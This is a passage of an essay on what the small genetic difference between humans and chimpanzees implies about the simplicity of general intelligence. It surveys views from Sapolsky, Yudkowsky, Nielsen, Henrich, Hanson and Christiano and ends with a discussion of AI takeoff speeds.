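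But most of that list would record which variants happened to be available. Suppose a trait depends on 1,000 positions with two equally common variants each, much like those Hledík and colleagues simulated. In an organism with one copy of each gene, selection can raise the trait's average by one standard deviation by raising the frequency of each variant that increases the trait from 50% to 51.6%. By their measure, this adds 0.72 bits to a genome. A shift of ten standard deviations adds a little over 70 bits.

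Increasing one trait therefore takes very little information, even when it changes a thousand positions in the genome, because almost any other set of variants that increase it would have worked as well. If the ancestral brain needed only more of something it already had, this supports the argument from a small genetic difference better than any list of genes does.

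## What the small difference implies about general intelligence

Writers who agree that evolution added little genetic information to the ape brain disagree about what it added. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky thinks it added neurons, while Yudkowsky thinks it mostly added better ways of using them. The economist Robin Hanson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich emphasise people's ability to learn from one another. These views have different implications for how hard it is to build general intelligence.

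### Sapolsky: the same neurons, more of them

In *The 2% Difference*, written after the chimpanzee genome was published, Sapolsky looks at what the differing genes do. Many concern smell, immunity or reproduction, and hardly any are specific to the brain. He doesn't find this surprising, because a human neuron looks like one from a chimpanzee, a rat or a sea slug under a microscope, and all of them use the same kinds of channels, pumps and chemical signals.

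He argues that the difference is in the number of neurons. In every embryo, the first cell committed to making neurons divides into two, then four, then eight. About a dozen rounds of division make enough neurons for a slug, and roughly 25 more make enough for a human. In a chimpanzee, the division stops a couple of rounds earlier. Relatively few genes control the number of rounds, and some of them differ between humans and chimpanzees.

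The arithmetic is about right. Doubling 37 times gives 137 billion cells, compared with the 86 billion neurons counted in human brains. Doubling 35 times gives 34 billion, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees. Sapolsky also wrote that genetic differences persist only if they bring some advantage. This is wrong for neutral changes, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

The psychologist Jessica Cantlon similarly says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* that "small incremental changes in processing power are sufficient" to explain the major advances in human intelligence.

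The shared cell types support Sapolsky's view, but the changes in wiring between association areas do not. People with microcephaly who learn to speak are stronger evidence against it.

### A loop count and a new module

A tiny edit to a computer program can have a large effect. Suppose a program grows an artificial brain by doubling the number of cells 35 times. Changing 35 to 37 flips two binary digits and quadruples the number of cells. By contrast, adding a grammar module with 1,000 lines of 40 characters takes 320,000 bits at eight bits per character, and the module might do nothing useful.

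An embryo has no such counter, but the 73 bits of changes in the enhancer HARE5 come close.

A few bits can matter, so their small number is no objection to Sapolsky. But the example also weakens the inference that a difference of a few bits implies a simple mind, because the instructions inside the loop perform all the computation. Someone can change how many times the loop runs without understanding those instructions or being able to write them.

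Repeating a step more times also helps only some programs. A chess program that looks one move further ahead usually plays better, but adding two numbers a second time doesn't improve a correct sum. Whether more neurons make an ape more intelligent therefore depends on how its brain already works.

### Yudkowsky: better use of the brain

Yudkowsky used the similarity of the two genomes in a 2008 debate with Hanson about how quickly AI might improve. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, two observers who have never seen intelligence before see the first humans. One of them, a sceptic, reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of the human genome, so if humans can trade ideas, chimpanzees will be 95% as good at it.

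The sceptic turned out to be wrong, and the other observer suggests several possible reasons. The benefits of learning may compound during childhood. Slightly better abstraction may let a mind search for ideas much faster. Thinking may also have a threshold, so that one missing part makes a large difference in ability. Yudkowsky admitted that the dialogue was only an analogy and proved nothing about AI, but it does show that similar genomes need not produce similar abilities.

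*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) develops the argument further, using human evolution as evidence on whether each improvement in thinking makes the next one harder to achieve.

Unlike Sapolsky, he thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is algorithmic, meaning it lies in how the brain processes information. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so he reasons that humans would probably have evolved much sooner if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, had been enough to produce them.

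He infers from the growth of the brain that the benefits of additional thinking kept outweighing the disadvantages of a larger brain. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and additional thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and using the energy elsewhere in the body. Brains grew instead. Economists know a similar effect from lighting, where people can spend more in total when light becomes cheaper.

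This is a reasonable argument that larger brains were useful, but a weaker one that their algorithms were better. Cooking, for example, could have provided enough energy for a large brain without any change in how the brain worked. Yudkowsky says that very little can be inferred from the growth about the size of the returns.

He also noted that evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*, so progress did not obviously slow down. Selection on the brain may have become stronger, which would hide some slowing. But each mutation still had to be useful enough to spread. A mutation with advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, that is 875 generations.

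The same formula limits how complicated a new brain mechanism could be. If one mutation is useful only once another is common, they have to spread one after the other. Yudkowsky concludes that the time since the split was too short for a mostly new organ to evolve, and that human brains should look like modified chimpanzee brains, which they do.

The short time since the split rules out rebuilding the whole brain from scratch, but not adding one elaborate new part. If each mutation took 875 generations to spread, 274 could have spread one after another, and more could have if each needed the previous one to be common but not universal. A mechanism built in 274 dependent steps could be complicated. Many independent mutations could also have spread at the same time.

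### How much the ape already had

These arguments all concern the step from ape to human. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, a textbook chapter on LibreTexts, the physicist Michael Nielsen asks whether human thought as a whole might have a simple explanation.

Nielsen starts with the 125 million base pairs that differ between humans and chimpanzees, which hold 250 million bits at two bits each. He assumes for the sake of argument that half of them concern the brain, which leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. That is as much information as 30 copies of the King James Bible. He thinks a group of specialists could together understand that much. Describing each of the brain's 100 trillion connections with ten numbers would take about 70 quadrillion bits, over half a billion times as much.

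This comparison sets a complete brain against only the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. A fairer comparison would use the complete human genome, which takes about 700 megabytes. The connections then need about 12 million times as much information as the genome, rather than half a billion times. Nielsen's main point still holds, since a genome can't list the connections. It must specify general rules for growing and adjusting them, and the 16 megabytes don't contain all of those rules.

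Nielsen raises this objection himself. He notes that chimpanzees are good thinkers and that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what they share with humans. He guesses that the most interesting principles are instead in the part that differs, but he offers no evidence for this.

His best evidence for simple principles concerns the part humans share with chimpanzees. In an experiment reported in 2000, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That area developed a disorderly version of the structures used for vision, and the ferrets could respond to lights in simple tests. This suggests that different parts of the cortex learn in similar ways. But the principle already exists in ferrets, so the human genetic changes didn't create it.

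The AI researcher Marvin Minsky took the opposite view, that intelligence comes from many different mechanisms working together. Overcoming Bias' *General Evolvable Brains* describes one way this could produce general ability. A brain might have a very large collection of mental tools and some simple ways to search for useful combinations. Each tool could be elaborate, even if the brain had little overall design. A small genetic change that improved the search or added a few tools might then greatly increase what the animal could do, but the intelligence as a whole would still be complex.

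### What if chimpanzees lost abilities?

The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may have had mental abilities that humans kept and chimpanzees lost. If so, genetic changes in the human lineage produced only part of the mental gap between the two species.

This would not increase the information that the human lineage added. But it would mean that more of human intelligence came from the ancestor's genome, which would make it harder to argue that human intelligence as a whole is simple because the human lineage added little.

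There is little evidence of such a loss. Archaeologists have not found advanced tools from the time of the common ancestor, and *Australopithecus*, which lived a few million years after the split, had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. If the lost abilities were older than the split from gorillas, gorillas must have lost them too. Tools and skull size don't reveal every mental ability, though, so a modest loss remains possible.

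### A megabyte is not small for a learning program

Although the estimated 1.5 to 2 megabytes of changes to functional DNA in the human lineage is tiny compared with the whole genome, it looks much larger when compared with the size of a program that learns.

Andrej Karpathy's llm.c contains a version of the training program for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in about 1,000 lines of C. At 40 characters a line, the program is 40 kilobytes long. The functional genetic changes are roughly 40 to 50 times that size. The changes in human accelerated regions alone take up 24 kilobytes, more than half the size of the program.

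Most of what a trained model can do comes from numbers learned in training rather than from its program. The smallest version of GPT-2 learns about 124 million numbers from text, which take up about 250 megabytes at 16 bits each. The program also needs a compiler and a computer to run, much as a genome needs a living cell.

The genetic addition can be small compared with the genome and still be large by an engineer's standard. The relevant changes could hold many different learning algorithms if they fill a megabyte, but they amount to less than a page of code if they fill only a few hundred bytes. The comparison doesn't prove that human intelligence needed a megabyte, since many functional changes have nothing to do with the brain. It also doesn't prove that 40 kilobytes would be enough, since GPT-2 is far from a human mind.

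### Short descriptions that are hard to find

The learning program is short, but researchers needed decades to find its main ideas. The genetic changes behind human intelligence may have required extraordinary luck, and we would not necessarily know, because even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asked how likely it was would live on such a planet.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012. Yudkowsky explains their result with an example of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks. Each lock normally takes more than five hours, so almost everyone fails. Among the few who open all five, a lock that usually takes 100 hours takes no longer on average than one that usually takes ten. This is because anyone who needed much longer ran out of time. The moments when the locks open are spread roughly at random through the five hours.

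If evolution on Earth had to pass several very unlikely steps, they should be scattered across its history. With five such steps over four billion years, the chance that a particular gap between two of them lasts six million years or less is below 1%. The change from an ape-like ancestor to a human took about that long, so it was probably not one of these steps. Yudkowsky also doubts that there was such a step between mouse-like ancestors and humans, but finds one more plausible between something like a spider and a lizard.

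The small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees supports the idea that evolution could easily find the human addition to the ape brain, but it doesn't show that the ape brain itself was easy to evolve. The unlikely steps in the evolution of intelligence may be among those that produced the first complex nervous systems, which apes and humans both inherited.

Yudkowsky doubts that steps that were hard for evolution would stop engineers for long. Engineers can plan, while evolution needs each intermediate form to work. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, for instance, because half a wheel is useless. But 10,000 breeding individuals over 240,000 generations make 2.4 billion lives, each of which tested a complete brain in a real environment, and that many tests would be expensive for an engineer to run.

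### Whether the genome limits what children inherit

A human genome does not contain what the parents learned, so children have to learn it again. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has called this a genomic bottleneck and suggests that it helped make humans good at unfamiliar tasks, because a species that can't inherit knowledge benefits from learning well. Others accept that children must relearn most things but disagree about why.

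One explanation is that the genome has no room for more useful DNA. Selection has to protect useful DNA from mutation, so room could be scarce even though most of the genome seems to do nothing and is little burden to keep. But the burden of protecting useful DNA need not become prohibitive as it accumulates, since each useful letter only has to provide enough benefit to offset the burden of preserving it. The failure of Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte bound also counts against lack of room as the main constraint.

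A second explanation is that genes act on the mind only indirectly, through development. They may be able to make a child more interested in people but not give it the knowledge of how to add. Animals do inherit some specific behaviours. For example, a deer can walk soon after birth. But evolution probably had a very long time to develop that skill, while toolmaking techniques change too quickly for evolution to encode them in genes.

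The simplest explanation is that children don't genetically inherit anything their parents learn. Evolution can add a skill to the genome only by selecting among mutations over many generations, however much room the genome has.

We might also expect evolution to find short descriptions even when the genome has room for longer ones. A solution that depends on only a few DNA letters leaves the others free to vary, so many different genomes contain it, and a blind search is more likely to find one of them. The small number of changes may therefore partly reflect how evolution searches, and a different route to the same abilities could take much more information.

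### Culture and the gap between societies

Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but no single human brain could have done it alone. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and people can pass on what they learn. As Yudkowsky points out, the more of our achievements we credit to population size and communication, the fewer we can credit to better brains.

Henrich makes the fullest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people survive less by working things out for themselves than by copying skills that earlier generations improved. One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that local people had long eaten safely, but they didn't know all the steps for preparing it and grew weaker as they ate it. The explorers had brains as good as those of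 the local people but lacked their knowledge of how to live there.

Henrich also argues that larger, better-connected populations can keep more complicated skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and its people later stopped making some tools their ancestors had used. Henrich attributes the loss to the small number of people left to learn from, though other anthropologists disagree.

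History also suggests that brains alone don't explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape*, DeLong puts the number of our ancestors alive 75,000 years ago at between 10,000 and 400,000, among perhaps two million great apes. He describes how this small group became an "anthology intelligence", able to think collectively. The human population has since grown to eight billion, while the genetic changes over that time have been minor compared with those since the split from chimpanzees.

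*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes culture as a second evolutionary search, which runs across many brains, works faster than genetic evolution and outlives the individuals who take part. It began when ideas started to reproduce faster than they died out, which a small change in the brain could have caused.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how sharp this threshold can be. Suppose each person who knows a skill passes it on to 0.95 people in the next generation. After 100 generations, less than 1% of the original number still know it. If people become about a tenth better at teaching or copying, so that each passes it on to 1.05 others, the number instead grows 130-fold. A slight difference in brains can therefore determine whether a society keeps its inventions or loses them. A society might also cross the threshold without a genetic change at that moment,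 since a denser population gives each person more chances to learn.

Hanson stressed the same process in a comment on *Surprised by Brains*. When human ancestors evolved important brain changes, chimpanzees could not copy them, because genes don't pass between the species. But among humans, innovations spread by imitation and communication as well as by one group replacing another.

The toddlers' lead over apes on social tasks fits the emphasis on culture, but culture can't be the whole explanation, because children evidently have a capacity for language that apes lack. Apes don't learn to speak even when people raise them. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language, with no adult to teach it to them, when schools brought them together from the late 1970s.

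The gap between human and chimpanzee societies therefore overstates the gap between their brains, but by an unknown amount. Culture also makes the argument from a small genetic difference more plausible, because if the genetic changes only had to start the accumulation of knowledge, they did not have to specify mathematics, engineering or anything else that people later worked out.

### What these writers conclude about building AI

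The physicist David Deutsch wrote in 2012 that we might be a single idea away from artificial general intelligence, because the information needed must lie in the few genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. But nobody knew how to build an artificial ape. A single idea would be enough only if the abilities we share with apes were also simple, or if engineers already knew how to build them.

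Nielsen favours the view that there is a simple algorithm for intelligence, but he calls this a prejudice and says he likes the idea mainly because optimism encourages people to try new things. His view also requires intelligence as a whole to be simple, which the genetic difference can't establish.

Yudkowsky avoids this mistake. He compares human intelligence to icing on a cake that apes already have. If engineers needed 80 years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they then needed another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*. His argument requires only that the addition is small and that it would be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution, however complicated ape intelligence is.

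The argument also assumes that engineers will first build a machine with an ape's abilities. Yudkowsky noted that machines already played chess better than people without thinking as people do. Language models have since learned to write essays and software, although nobody built an ape-level machine first. The order in which evolution produced abilities is thus a poor guide to the order in which engineers will produce them.

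Yudkowsky's larger forecast was that an AI able to improve its own design could quickly leave people far behind. The count of genetic differences gives this little support, because the forecast depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next, and a count of bits doesn't measure that. In a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he says that relying on the threshold our ancestors crossed would make a simpler story, but that he has several separate reasons for the forecast. One commenter on his post *Hard Takeoff* objected that without quantitative predictions he couldn't say that the process might take an hour or a day but not six months.

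If culture explains most of the human advantage over chimpanzees, AI might not make a similar leap. People crossed the threshold of accumulating knowledge once, and an AI that learned from them would start beyond it. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed it, since they pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing, whereas AIs could copy themselves and share what they learn directly. He thinks it unlikely that such a young species has already passed every important threshold. Either view could be true even if intelligence is not simple.

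Hanson expected progress to come from many contributors. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computers, yet his team never got far ahead of everyone else and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few important ones. His conclusion is compatible with a small genetic addition, since a short list of changes to a brain can depend on a vast number of earlier ones, but it conflicts with the idea that general intelligence is easy to build.

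The AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over Hanson's side of the argument, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argued in 2018 that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes that greatly improved these abilities could remain unused for a long time, until selection began to favour them. AI developers look for useful abilities from the start, so they should find such changes earlier and see smaller jumps. Christiano accepts that a small genetic change had an enormous effect, but attributes the suddenness of that effect to what evolution was selecting for. His argument holds only to the extent that developers can recognise and measure the abilities that will turn out to matter.
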